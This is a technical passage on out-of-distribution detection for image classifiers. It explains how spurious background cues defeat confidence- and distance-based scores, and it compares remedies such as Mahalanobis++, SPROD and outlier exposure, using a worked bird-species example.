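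In practice, novel inputs commonly share a background or other spurious cue with the training classes. Zhang and Ranganath (2023) point out in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection* that deployed systems tend to capture anomalies and known inputs in the same settings. For example, a camera beside a pond photographs known and unfamiliar species against the same water.

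### Invariant and environmental features

Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe an image as

$$x=\tau(z_{\text{inv}},z_e),$$

where $\tau$ turns two sets of hidden properties into pixels. The invariant features $z_{\text{inv}}$ are what makes the bird a waterbird, such as the shape of its beak and claws. The environmental features $z_e$, such as the water, aren't essential to the class but may be correlated with it. A spurious OOD input combines the environmental features of the training data with content from outside the training classes. An ordinary OOD input, such as a cat indoors, shares neither.

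They tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto scenes of water or land. The correlation $r$ is the share of waterbirds on water, which equals the share of landbirds on land. At $r=0.5$, the background does not predict the label. The spurious OOD images were water and land scenes without the pasted birds, and the ordinary ones were house numbers and two sets of other scenes. The table gives the FPR95 of the energy score on a ResNet-18, averaged over four runs.

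| Correlation in training | Spurious OOD | Ordinary OOD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.89% | 19.20% |
| 0.7 | 74.22% | 37.35% |
| 0.9 | 74.39% | 51.32% |

On average, the classifier labelled 93.9% of the water scenes as waterbirds and 80.7% of the land scenes as landbirds. A bias towards one class can't explain both figures, so the background must be driving the predictions.

The correlation's effect on spurious OOD inputs is less certain. FPR95 rose by 14.5 points, but its standard deviation across runs was 12 to 13 points, and nearly all of the rise came before $r=0.7$. The detector also accepted 60% of the scenes when the background carried no information about the label, so a shared background is a problem even without a spurious correlation.

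A second experiment gives clearer evidence that the correlation matters. Ming and colleagues trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones on coloured backgrounds, then tested it on other digits with the same background colours. As the share of training digits that appeared on their class's usual colours rose from 50% to 90%, FPR95 rose from 5.4% to 30.5%.

Ordinary accuracy barely reflects these problems. On Waterbirds it fell only from 96.9% to 94.7% as $r$ rose from 0.5 to 0.9, and on the digits it stayed above 99.9%.

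### Distance scores on the same networks

Ming and colleagues also compared scores on networks trained with a strong correlation ($r=0.7$ for Waterbirds). Each cell gives FPR95 on spurious OOD inputs, then on ordinary OOD inputs. The Gram score measures how closely correlations among a network's activations match those in training.

| Score | Waterbirds | Faces (CelebA) | Coloured digits |
|---|---|---|---|
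| MSP | 74.68 / 47.53 | 83.70 / 22.60 | 42.99 / 3.15 |
| Energy | 74.22 / 37.35 | 71.28 / 13.94 | 30.45 / 7.65 |
| Mahalanobis | 69.35 / 0.80 | 78.75 / 2.33 | 14.97 / 0.04 |
| Gram | 58.25 / 0.65 | 81.21 / 3.11 | 4.33 / 0.05 |

On Waterbirds, the Mahalanobis score makes almost no errors on ordinary OOD inputs and beats MSP by 47 points. On spurious OOD inputs, it beats MSP by only 5 points and still accepts more than two thirds of the scenes, a failure that a test without spurious inputs would miss.

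On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the classifier separated grey hair from other hair, and about 83% of the grey-haired people in training were men. The spurious OOD inputs were bald men, who share the male cue but have no hair, and the classifier labelled 86.5% of them as grey-haired. Energy had a better (lower) FPR95 than the Mahalanobis score but a slightly worse AUROC (82.0% against 83.1%), so distance-based scores don't reliably beat logit-based scores on spurious inputs. The class definition is also debatable, since a bald man could reasonably count as "not grey-haired".

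### Why confidence can't be trusted

The theorem of Ming and colleagues shows that a classifier can be confident about an input with no invariant features at all. There are two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and both kinds of feature are Gaussian:

$$z_{\text{inv}}\sim\mathcal N(y\mu_{\text{inv}},\sigma_{\text{inv}}^2I),\qquad z_e\sim\mathcal N(y\mu_e,\sigma_e^2I).$$

The invariant mean and spread are the same in every environment, while $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ can differ. The argument has four steps.

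1. The best classifier for one environment uses the background, because the background helps to predict the label. One might hope to prevent this by demanding a single rule that is best in every environment.
2. That demand isn't enough. If the environments' means are linearly independent and there are no more environments than background dimensions, some direction $p$ makes $p^\top\mu_e/\sigma_e^2$ equal the same number $\beta$ in all of them. A rule that gives $p^\top z_e$ a weight of $2\beta$ then meets the demand while still using the background.
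3. Now take a novel input whose invariant part is perpendicular to $\mu_{\text{inv}}$, so that it favours neither class. If the two classes are equally common, the classifier's confidence in class $+1$ depends only on the background:

$$P(y=1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2\beta p^\top z_e}}.$$

4. For any confidence $c$ between 0 and 1, a background with $p^\top z_e=\frac{1}{2\beta}\log\frac{c}{1-c}$ produces it.

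With $\beta=1$ and $\sigma_e=1$, 99% confidence requires a background value of about 2.3. Images from class $+1$ have an average background value of 1 with a standard deviation of 1, so roughly one in ten reaches 2.3. The theorem proves only that such inputs exist, and how often they occur depends on $\beta$ and $\sigma_e$.

Ming and colleagues tried five training methods meant to discourage reliance on the environment. The best one lowered the energy score's FPR95 from 74.2% to 70.8% on Waterbirds and from 71.3% to 68.8% on CelebA, but both drops were within the variation between runs. This fits the theorem but doesn't prove that the networks had learned a direction like $p$. Zhang and Ranganath had more success with training that makes the features independent of the background, which improved both output-based and feature-based detection.

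The theorem concerns the classifier's confidence, so the distance to a class mean needs a separate calculation. An input can get 99% confidence and still lie far from every training feature, because displacements that favour neither class don't change the confidence.

### The same model with distances

Suppose the network's feature is $h=(z_{\text{inv}},z_e)$, with $s$ invariant and $d_e$ environmental dimensions. A waterbird on water belongs to class $+1$, whose mean is $(\mu_{\text{inv}},\mu_e)$. Its squared Mahalanobis distance from that mean averages $s+d_e$, because each coordinate adds 1 on average.

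An empty lake has the same distribution of $z_e$. Assume that its invariant part has the usual spread but centres on zero instead of $\mu_{\text{inv}}$. Its expected squared distance to the waterbird mean is then

$$s+d_e+\frac{\|\mu_{\text{inv}}\|^2}{\sigma_{\text{inv}}^2}.$$

The last term is the margin, which alone separates the lake image from a real waterbird. The background adds nothing to the margin, but its $d_e$ coordinates still add noise. By the earlier approximation for dilution, a margin of 16 across 512 dimensions gives an AUROC of only 64%. An image of a house number also differs in its background, which can make its margin much larger. This would explain how the same score can be nearly perfect on ordinary OOD inputs and poor on spurious OOD inputs.

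The margin exists only if the network kept the invariant features. If it kept only the background, then $h=z_e$, both images have an expected squared distance of $d_e$, and the margin is zero. Li and colleagues call this case indistinguishable features. No score computed from those features can separate the lake from the waterbird.

The assumption about spread also matters. If every invariant coordinate were exactly zero without a bird, the lake image's distance from the waterbird mean would lose the $s$ units that ordinary variation contributes. With $s=20$ and $\|\mu_{\text{inv}}\|^2/\sigma_{\text{inv}}^2=16$, the image would be closer to that mean than waterbirds are on average.

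A novel bird can be harder to detect than an empty lake. If the bird's invariant features centre on $\nu$, the margin is $\|\mu_{\text{inv}}-\nu\|^2/\sigma_{\text{inv}}^2$. For a close relative of the training class, with $\nu=0.8\,\mu_{\text{inv}}$, this is only 4% of the empty lake's margin, so a detector that rejects empty lakes may still accept a duck from outside the training classes.

### Known birds in unusual places

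A spurious correlation also affects the scores of inputs from known classes. Suppose one coordinate records the background, with water at $+3$, land at $-3$ and a standard deviation of 1 around each, and 90% of training waterbirds are on water. The waterbird mean for this coordinate is 2.4 and the variance is 4.24. On average, the coordinate adds 0.3 to the squared distance of a waterbird on water and 7.1 to that of a waterbird on land. If the lack of a bird adds 4 to the squared distance, an empty lake looks more familiar on average than a waterbird on land.

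The threshold makes this worse. Waterbirds on land are 10% of the known waterbird photographs, so a detector that accepts 95% of all waterbirds must accept at least half of those on land. A threshold loose enough to do that also accepts many of the lake photographs.

Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, address this with a method called SPROD, which gives such minority groups their own means, or prototypes. It has three stages:

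1. Scale every training feature to unit length and average the features of each class.
2. Classify the training images by their nearest class mean. Split each class into the images this gets right and those it gets wrong, with a separate group for each wrong answer, and average each group.
3. Reassign every image to the nearest group mean within its own class, then compute the means again.

The score is the Euclidean distance to the nearest of these means. The waterbirds that stage 2 misclassifies as landbirds tend to be those on land, so waterbirds on land get their own mean. In the example, their distance would no longer include the extra 6.8, while the lake image would still be distant because it has no bird. The method needs no background labels, novel images or retraining.

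The method depends on informative mistakes. If the class means classify every training image correctly, stage 2 creates no new groups and the method reduces to ordinary class means. A single mislabelled photograph can also create its own group and extend the region the detector accepts.

### Results on five datasets

Zohrabi and colleagues tested SPROD on pretrained networks without training them further on the biased datasets. In UrbanCars, the cues are the background and an extra object beside the car, and the novel images show both without a car. Animals MetaCoCo contains photographs of 26 kinds of animal in eight settings, and two kinds are withheld at a time. Spurious ImageNet contains real photographs of cues alone, such as a bird feeder with no hummingbird that a classifier labels as a hummingbird. The table gives AUROC, then FPR95, for a ResNet-50.

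| Score | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars | Animals | Spurious ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 62.3 / 87.9 | 46.0 / 98.7 | 38.5 / 97.3 | 79.7 / 83.8 | 83.1 / 74.1 |
| ViM | 79.6 / 61.4 | 50.4 / 96.2 | 60.7 / 69.0 | 78.6 / 86.6 | 77.4 / 79.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 90.2 / 49.2 | 57.8 / 96.0 | 91.8 / 39.0 | 62.9 / 93.0 | 58.4 / 90.5 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 59.4 / 91.7 | 33.6 / 99.6 | 47.4 / 95.3 | 81.9 / 83.4 | 68.8 / 88.1 |
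| Nearest neighbour | 98.6 / 4.8 | 54.5 / 94.4 | 91.1 / 42.5 | 79.7 / 79.9 | 77.4 / 70.4 |
| SPROD | 98.8 / 4.7 | 61.6 / 93.7 | 97.4 / 19.0 | 82.1 / 70.1 | 85.3 / 58.0 |

SPROD has the highest AUROC on every dataset, but the size of its advantage varies. On UrbanCars, its FPR95 is less than half that of the nearest-neighbour score. On Waterbirds, the nearest-neighbour score is almost as good as SPROD, probably because it doesn't assume one compact cluster per class. On Spurious ImageNet, three other scores in the study have a lower FPR95 than SPROD.

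Relative Mahalanobis distance does badly on the three datasets with two classes because it keeps only directions in which the class means differ, and two means differ in just one direction. On Waterbirds, that direction separates waterbirds from landbirds. The features that distinguish both kinds of bird from an empty scene lie mostly in other directions, which relative distance cancels. With 24 known animal classes, it keeps up to 23 directions and comes within 0.2 points of SPROD.

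The animal test is closest to the case of an unlisted bird, because its novel images show an animal, not just a scene. On this test, the nearest-neighbour score and MSP tie on AUROC, and the plain Mahalanobis score is far lower. With Swin-B, a stronger transformer, SPROD and MSP tie at 92.7%. The large advantage of distance-based scores on Waterbirds and UrbanCars therefore may not extend to novel animals in familiar settings.

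Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022) found a sharper version of this contrast with CLIP in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*. On the spurious Waterbirds test, where the novel images are scenes without a bird, the Mahalanobis score on CLIP's unmodified image features had an FPR95 of 2.2%, compared with 39.6% for MSP after training a linear layer on the biased data. The ranking reversed when the ten known and twenty novel classes were similar ImageNet classes, such as dogs and wolves. The Mahalanobis score then accepted 78.3% of the novel images, and MSP accepted 9.4%.

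### When further training helps or hurts

Training a network on the biased dataset can remove the invariant features that the margin depends on. Zohrabi and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and found that fine-tuning generally made spurious OOD inputs harder to detect, especially for feature-based scores. Raising the spurious correlation from 0.5 to 0.9 hurt output-based scores more than feature-based ones.

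CelebA may be an exception. SPROD still accepts about 94% of the bald men, and the Mahalanobis score's AUROC on untrained ResNet-18 features is 58.9%. In the 2021 experiments, a ResNet-18 trained on hair colour reached 83.1%. The two studies used different hair classes and correlations, so their results aren't directly comparable. But general-purpose features may contain little information about hair, in which case training on the task would add information the detector needs.

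The choice of score matters even when the features are the same. Zohrabi and colleagues converted SPROD's distances into class probabilities with softmax and used the highest probability as the score. Detection became much worse, particularly on the datasets with two classes. Softmax uses only the differences between distances, so an image far from both means can still get a high probability if it is much closer to one than to the other.

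In 2026, Dai and colleagues linked failures on near classes to simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to rely on the parts of an image that are easiest to learn. Their detector uses the combination of objects as evidence, so it could flag a boat where a bird usually appears. It might also flag a duck on a lawn even when ducks are a training class, so testers should also check unusual combinations of known things.

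### Pairing each cue with novel content

A test for spurious OOD starts with a table of how often each training label appears with each background, nearby object and camera. Any cue that appears much more often with some species than with others may be spurious. The test then needs images that show each such cue with novel content, and images of the same content without the cue for comparison.

| Photograph | What a wrong decision suggests |
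|---|---|
| Open water, no bird | The background is enough for acceptance |
| Boat on open water | The background outweighs an obviously foreign object |
| Unlisted duck on open water | Resemblance, background or both cause acceptance |
| Unlisted duck on a lawn | Resemblance is enough without the usual background |
| Listed duck on a lawn | The detector mistakes a missing cue for a new species |

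The most useful comparison is between the two photographs of the unlisted duck. If the detector accepts 80% of these ducks on water and 50% on lawns, the water raises the acceptance rate by 30 percentage points. Comparing an unlisted duck on water with a photograph of a house number would mix the effects of subject and background.

Photographs of every combination may be scarce, but software can create them. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) notes that Waterbirds includes pixel-level outlines of its birds, so a tester can cut out a bird and paste it onto any scene. The tester should cut and paste listed and unlisted birds in the same way, onto the same scenes. In the standard Waterbirds test, the known images are composites but the novel scenes are not, so a detector could partly succeed by recognising the pasting.

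The test photographs of known classes also need enough unusual combinations of class and cue. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) rebuilds UrbanCars so that the background and the object each match the car's class in 95% of training images, while the test set has 125 images of every combination of the three. For a bird classifier, the same design would include as many test photographs of ducks on lawns as of ducks on water. Because the threshold depends on the mixture of combinations, the tester should still set it on the mixture expected in use, then report the acceptance rate for each combination separately.

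Scenes meant to contain no birds need a manual check for distant birds. A linear oracle can then show whether the features distinguish these scenes from listed waterbirds on the same water. If the oracle succeeds and the detector fails, separate means for minority groups or a nearest-neighbour score may help. If both fail, the network has probably kept too little information about anything but the background, and the options include different features or additional training. *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2025), for example, proposes training with background patches as stand-ins for novel inputs.

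## Choosing a remedy and knowing its cost

If the linear oracle separates an unlisted duck from listed ducks but the detector doesn't, the owner can change the score without retraining the network. This is quick and easy to undo, and it doesn't change how the classifier names listed birds. If the oracle fails too, and a nonlinear classifier does no better, the network probably needs retraining. That takes time and can reduce accuracy on listed species, so it makes sense to try other scores first.

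### Scaling features to unit length

Mahalanobis++ changes one thing about the Mahalanobis score. It divides every training feature by its length, computes the class means and pooled covariance from the scaled features, and scales each new feature in the same way before measuring its distance:

$$z=\frac{h}{\|h\|_2},\qquad S(x)=-\min_c\,(z-m_c)^\top\Sigma_z^{-1}(z-m_c),$$

where $m_c$ and $\Sigma_z$ are the class means and pooled covariance of the scaled training features.

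Features are scaled because the ordinary score assumes the same spread for every class. If features came from Gaussian distributions with a shared covariance $\Sigma$, their squared lengths within class $c$ would average $\|\mu_c\|^2+\text{tr}(\Sigma)$ and stay fairly close to that value. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein found that the lengths vary far more than this in a SwinV2-B transformer, both within and between classes. Long features tended to score as unfamiliar and short ones as familiar, whether or not the image came from a known class.

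Pooling variance across classes whose features differ in length can make an unfamiliar class look ordinary. In an invented example, sparrow features have length 10 and a standard deviation of 1 along some direction perpendicular to the class mean, and gull features have length 30 and a standard deviation of 3 along the same direction. With equal numbers of photographs, the pooled variance is $(1+9)/2=5$. A bunting, which is not a training class, has features of length 10 and lies 3 units from the sparrow mean in that direction. This is three times the sparrows' standard deviation, but it adds only $9/5=1.8$ to the squared distance, the same as a gull adds on average. Scaling all features to length 1 gives both species a standard deviation of about 0.1 and puts the bunting 0.3 from the sparrow mean. The bunting then adds 9 to the squared distance, while ordinary sparrows and gulls add about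 1.

Müller and Hein measured how much the variances of individual classes differ from the pooled variances. Scaling cut the difference from 0.26 to 0.12 for SwinV2-B. For a vision transformer trained with a recipe called augreg, it was 0.05 before and after, so scaling had little to correct. Across 44 ImageNet networks, scaling lowered the average FPR95 over five novel sets from 42.5% to 34.9%, and the average reduction on NINCO was 10.9 points. Scaling did not help three networks, two of them trained with augreg. For one of these, FPR95 rose from 25.7% to 28.3%.

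The lack of scaling also explains why black images are accepted as familiar, and adding it largely fixes the problem. An image with little variation tends to produce small activations and therefore a short feature, which the unscaled score marks as familiar. On three networks, the unscaled score failed 5, 10 and 14 of 17 tests with such synthetic images, while the scaled score passed all of them.

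Mahalanobis++ does less well on SSB-hard. On each of the three networks for which the paper compares the full range of scores, some other score had a lower FPR95. The difference was about one percentage point on two of them, but on SwinV2-B, energy had an FPR95 of 47.8% and Mahalanobis++ 62.0%. All three networks were pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which contains the SSB-hard classes, so the comparison may not hold for species a network has never seen. Scaling also discards any evidence in the feature's length. But Mahalanobis++ has no settings to tune, so it is a good first replacement for the plain Mahalanobis score.

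### Adding the variance of distances across classes

MahaVar, the detector of Kim and Yoon, starts from the same scaled features. It computes the squared distance $d_c$ to every class mean and combines the smallest with the variance of all of them:

$$S(x)=-\min_c d_c+\alpha\,\text{Var}_c(d_c).$$

A known image usually has one small distance and many large, similar ones, so its distances have a high variance. The smallest distance tends to stand out less for novel images. The constant $\alpha$ sets how much weight this difference gets.

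Kim and Yoon prove a version of this for ordinary Euclidean distance, using features that have been centred and then scaled to unit length. They assume that the class means have equal length $R$, sum to zero and lie at equal distances $K$ from one another, as in neural collapse. Every known feature must lie within $\varepsilon$ of its class mean, with $\varepsilon<K/2$. The theorem states that a known image has a higher variance than a novel one if the novel feature $z$ satisfies

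$$\max_c|z^\top\mu_c|<\frac{R(R-\varepsilon)}{\sqrt{C-1}}.$$

The proof starts from the squared distance to class $c$, which is $1+R^2-2z^\top\mu_c$. Its variance across classes is therefore four times that of the dot products $z^\top\mu_c$. The dot products sum to zero, so if none exceeds $t$ in size, the variance of the squared distances is at most $4t^2$. For known images, this variance is at least $4R^2(R-\varepsilon)^2/(C-1)$ under the assumptions, and the condition ensures that $4t^2$ is smaller.

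The theorem's condition excludes novel classes that closely resemble a training class. With 100 classes, it requires the novel feature to be at least 84 degrees from every class mean, even in the best case of $R=1$ and $\varepsilon=0$. A bunting that resembles a listed sparrow is much closer than that. Kim and Yoon also show that under this condition the smallest distance already ranks the two images correctly, so the theorem covers only cases where the variance isn't needed.

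A formula from their proofs is more useful for near classes. If $\rho$ is the squared length of the part of $z$ that lies in the subspace spanned by the class means, then

$$\text{Var}_c(d_c)=\frac{4R^2\rho}{C-1}.$$

The variance therefore depends only on how much of the feature lies in that subspace. This is close to what NECO measures. The table applies the formula to invented features, using 100 classes and $R=1$.

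| Image | Smallest squared distance | $\rho$ | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed sparrow | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.038 |
| Unlisted bunting, differs only inside the subspace | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.040 |
| Unlisted bunting, differs only outside it | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.036 |
| Even blend of sparrow and finch | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.040 |
| House number | 1.40 | 0.09 | 0.004 |

The blend has two equally small distances, but its variance is as high as that of a perfect known image. The first bunting ties with the sparrow on distance and has a higher variance, so MahaVar rates it as more familiar than a real sparrow. A near novel image can score like a known one if it lies as close to a class mean as that class's own images do and any remaining difference lies inside the subspace. This is likely when the network has encoded only the differences between listed species.

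A detector can catch the second bunting because its variance is lower than the sparrow's. The variance can also correct a small error in the distance. Suppose a sparrow has a smallest distance of 0.12 and $\rho=1.00$, while a bunting has a smallest distance of 0.10 and $\rho=0.90$. Their variances differ by 0.004, so any $\alpha$ above about 5 restores the right order, but no $\alpha$ would do so if the two birds had the same $\rho$.

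On real images, Kim and Yoon found that $\rho$ was higher on average for known images than for novel ones in all 22 combinations of network and dataset with enough feature dimensions. MahaVar's gain over Mahalanobis++ on near classes is small. It raised AUROC by about 1.5 points on SSB-hard and NINCO, made no difference for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, and lowered AUROC by half a point for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. Choosing $\alpha$ also requires novel images. A variant without $\alpha$ divides the variance by the smallest distance and did about as well as the tuned score on a ResNet-50.

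### Logit scores and combinations

A logit score may already be the best choice for unfamiliar classes closely related to the training classes. In *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*, Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on 745 bird species and tested them on 297 other species, each in the same genus as a training species. With groups of five networks, the maximum logit reached an AUROC of 70.1%, disagreement between the networks 67.0%, and distance to the nearest training feature 64.1%. Disagreement did better than the maximum logit only on the most distant inputs, such as plants and fungi.

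Logit scores fail in a different way, because they respond to uncertainty about the label. This is why Li and colleagues got an AUROC of only about 60% when they used logit scores to distinguish ImageNet photographs with several correct labels from ImageNet-OOD images. A photograph of two listed species at one feeder could cause the same problem in a bird classifier. Cropping the photograph to one bird before scoring would probably help, but it can't help when the uncertainty comes from two listed species looking alike.

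Training several networks and measuring their disagreement doesn't remove the problem either. Disagreement shrinks as the networks see more photographs of listed species, even though the unlisted species are just as unfamiliar as before. Li and colleagues tested a related method on a task with three classes. The method averages over many plausible versions of a classifier's last layer. As they added training data, its detection got worse and approached that of a single classifier.

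Combining a distance score with a logit score helps when their errors differ. Suppose each has an AUROC of 76% on a novel class, and the two have independent errors and the same spread. Their sum then has an AUROC of 84%. But if the second score carries no information about that class, adding it lowers the AUROC from 76% to 69%.

Li and colleagues found both outcomes when they added normalised Mahalanobis and MSP scores. The sum improved detection on Textures for some networks but gave no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. ViM, which also combines the two kinds of information, didn't consistently beat simpler methods. An owner should therefore test a combination on close relatives of the training classes, such as buntings, because a gain on textures is weak evidence of a gain on those.

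### Training with outliers

When the features don't separate two species, the most direct remedy is to show the network examples of what it should reject. Outlier exposure adds a set of such images, called outliers, and trains the network to spread its probability evenly over all $C$ classes when it sees one. With $u$ for the uniform distribution and $\beta$ for a weight, the loss is

$$L=\mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}\big[\text{CE}(p(x),y)\big]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\big[\text{CE}(p(x'),u)\big],$$

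where CE is the usual cross-entropy.

If the network can find a difference between outliers and known images, this loss rewards encoding it. If it can't, the loss makes the network less sure of the known class. Suppose a classifier has 100 species, $\beta=0.5$, and the outliers are buntings whose features are identical to those of an equally common sparrow. The probability of "sparrow" that minimises the loss is

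$$\frac{1+\beta/C}{1+\beta}=\frac{1.005}{1.5}=67\%.$$

Real sparrows then get 67% confidence too, and the detector still can't tell them from buntings.

Li and colleagues found a wider drawback of training with outliers. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without outliers from Tiny ImageNet, three times each. The outliers improved detection on most of the novel sets, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers. Accuracy fell on ordinary test images, and it fell by more than 10% on known classes in a changed style, including corrupted images and photographs from other collections. Training a network to be uncertain about a broad range of unusual images can evidently make it uncertain about unusual images of known classes too. For a bird classifier that has to work in fog, the loss of accuracy could outweigh the improvement in detection.

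Mixture outlier exposure adapts outlier exposure to classes that differ only in small details. It blends a known image with an outlier and blends the training targets in the same proportion. For a mixture of 70% sparrow and 30% outlier, with 100 species, the outlier's 30% is split evenly among all the species, so the target is 70.3% for the sparrow and 0.3% for each other species. If ordinary outliers all lie far from the sparrows, they teach the network nothing about the space in between. The mixtures fill that space, so confidence should fall gradually as an image departs from the known class. Li, Huang and Guan (2026), in *Dual Feature Decoupling for Fine-Grained OOD Detection*, credit the method with this smoother decline. The 2023 paper that introduced the method also presented four fine-grained test sets, on which existing detectors performed poorly.

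The mixtures still depend on which outliers are used. If the outliers are chairs and lorries, a mixture looks like a sparrow with part of a lorry showing through, while a bunting looks like a complete bird with a slightly different bill. Training on such mixtures may make the network respond to the blending rather than to the shape of the bill.

Synthetic outliers don't require collecting other images, but they still rely on a similar guess about where novel images fall. BootOOD blends the features of different training classes, and Ye and colleagues use patches of background. Neither closely resembles a near relative of one listed species. For birds, a better imitation might be a photograph of a sparrow with a finch's bill pasted on, since everything else would match a listed species. The network could learn to recognise the pasting itself, so the owner would also have to paste sparrow bills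 onto sparrows and label those images as sparrows.

### An "unknown" class

A classifier can also have a separate label for outliers, which gives it 101 possible answers for 100 species. Li and colleagues tested this by training a ResNet-18 on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboard and porcupine, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "unknown". When tested on the other CIFAR-100 classes, the network recognised bottles and cans as unknown, because they resemble cups, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

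They conclude that the examples must represent the inputs to come and share some common structure. They consider this unrealistic in many applications, such as driving, where each unfamiliar object may be different. A bird classifier is an easier case, because field guides list the species that occur in a region. Its owner could collect photographs of 30 local species missing from the classifier's classes and put them in one new class. That may work well for those 30, but it would help little with an escaped cage bird from another continent. If the owner knows each species' name, 30 separate classes are also more useful to users than one class called "unknown".

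### Training for finer distinctions

Other methods try to make the network learn more detail using only the listed species. Lang and colleagues propose hierarchy-adversarial training, which discourages features that only identify broad groups. For example, a general sparrow shape identifies a genus, and an unlisted sparrow has it too. If the network relies more on details specific to each species, the unlisted sparrow may match fewer of them.

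The network has one output layer for species and further ones for broader groups such as genus and family. With $L_0$ as the loss for species and $L_t$ as the losses for the broader groups, the part of the network that produces the features minimises

$$L_0-\lambda\sum_{t\ge1}L_t .$$

The layers for the broader groups meanwhile minimise their own losses. This opposition matters because minimising the whole expression directly would also adjust those layers, as the supplement to *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* points out. They could then lower the total just by giving bad answers, without changing the features. In practice, training reverses the sign of the gradient as it passes from these layers back into the rest of the network.

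The table gives maximum-logit results for unlisted birds in the same genus as a listed bird. The second method also trains on the broader groups but encourages the network to recognise them.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC, one network | AUROC, five networks combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.4% | 68.0% | 70.1% |
| Encourages broad groups | 66.6% | 69.3% | 71.1% |
| Discourages broad groups | 67.6% | 69.9% | 72.7% |

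Discouraging broad groups raises AUROC by about two points for a single network and doesn't hurt accuracy. It is less clear why this helps, because encouraging broad groups also helps. On insects, the two methods tie at 76.6% for single networks, compared with 75.3% for ordinary training. Some of the benefit may come simply from using the extra labels. *Learning State-Based Node Representations from a Class Hierarchy for Fine-Grained Open-Set Detection* (2025) is based on the opposite expectation, that a hierarchy helps a model recognise subtle differences between similar classes.

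Hierarchy-adversarial training made the detector worse on more distant inputs, and a larger $\lambda$ reduced accuracy on known species. Lang and colleagues suggest that an owner without novel images choose a small $\lambda$ that leaves validation accuracy intact. They also found that training on species labels gave better detection than training on genus, family or order labels, even when the novel birds belonged to other families. An owner whose photographs are labelled by subspecies or sex could try training on those labels and merging the answers afterwards, although the experiments didn't test labels finer than species.

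Dual feature decoupling tries to separate the content of an image from its style and background. It adds two modules to a ResNet. The first blends two ways of normalising activations, one that uses statistics from a whole batch of images and one that uses each image alone:

$$f=\gamma f_{\text{batch}}+(1-\gamma)f_{\text{image}} .$$

Normalising each image separately removes differences in style but also some differences between classes, so the network learns the balance $\gamma$. The module then splits the result into frequencies. It keeps their phase, which mostly carries shape, and adjusts their amplitude, which mostly carries style.

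The second module makes the network reconstruct the photograph from its features. A map of the regions that most influenced the predicted class divides the photograph into foreground and background. Training rewards accurate reconstruction of the foreground and poor reconstruction of the background. This addresses the problem of missing information quite directly, because the features must include the shape of a bird's bill to reconstruct the bird, even if no label depends on that shape.

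Li, Huang and Guan report improvements on several fine-grained datasets of aircraft, cars, butterflies and North American birds. Two of their assumptions are risky for birds. They treat colour and texture as style, yet a yellow breast or a streaked wing may be what separates two species. They also rely on the map to identify the foreground, but the map shows what the classifier already uses. If the classifier recognises ducks by the water, the water may count as foreground, and the module would then preserve the wrong information. Their method also uses web images as outliers during training, so an owner who adopts it has to check what those images contain.

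### A decision for 100 bird species

Suppose a wildlife group has a classifier for 100 species and receives 10,000 photographs a week. Another 30 species occur regularly in the region. The figures that follow are invented.

The group collects photographs of the 30 unlisted species from its usual contributors and grades each species by its similarity to the closest listed one. It uses ten species, including several close relatives, to choose a remedy and keeps the other twenty for one final test. For each of the ten, it computes AUROC against new photographs of the closest listed species. Four of the results follow.

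| Unlisted species | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | Maximum logit | Linear oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunting | 55% | 56% | 57% | 61% |
| Warbler | 60% | 76% | 72% | 92% |
| Duck | 63% | 70% | 66% | 90% |
| Owl | 95% | 97% | 96% | 99% |

Mahalanobis++ is the obvious first change to try. It improves detection of the warbler by 16 points, has no settings to tune and doesn't change the classifier. Before adopting it, the group checks that the new score doesn't reject many more listed birds in fog or at dusk than the old one did.

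The duck is worth re-examining because its oracle performs much better than any of the scores. When the group divides the duck photographs by background, Mahalanobis++ reaches 82% on lawns and 58% on water. The listed duck almost always appears on water, so a water background probably makes the two ducks harder to tell apart. The group can give listed ducks on land and on water separate means, or compare an unlisted duck only with listed ducks on the same background. If neither works, it can collect more photographs of listed ducks on land and retrain.

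Even the oracle does little better than chance on the bunting, and neither a small nonlinear classifier nor an oracle trained on an earlier layer improves on it. A better detection score would therefore help little. Hierarchy-adversarial training could be worth trying, but a gain of two or three points, as in the experiments on birds, would still leave most buntings undetected. The remaining options are to ask a person or to train the classifier to recognize buntings.

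Asking a person to check the photographs that score as least familiar would be inefficient. With an AUROC of 56% and roughly Gaussian scores, a threshold that flags half of the buntings also flags about 42% of the sparrows. If the other listed species have similar scores, the person would have to check about 4,000 listed birds a week.

It is better to send photographs to a person according to the predicted species. Suppose 300 sparrows and 60 buntings arrive each week, and the detector accepts 285 of the sparrows and 55 of the buntings. If the classifier calls all of these sparrows, the person has 340 photographs to check, which takes just under two hours at 20 seconds each. About 16% of them are buntings. In general, review is worthwhile if

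$$\text{share of wrong names}\times\text{cost of a wrong name}>\text{cost of one check}.$$

Here that means a wrong record must take more than about two minutes to find and correct later. It probably does in a survey of a rare sparrow, but probably not in a casual photo app.

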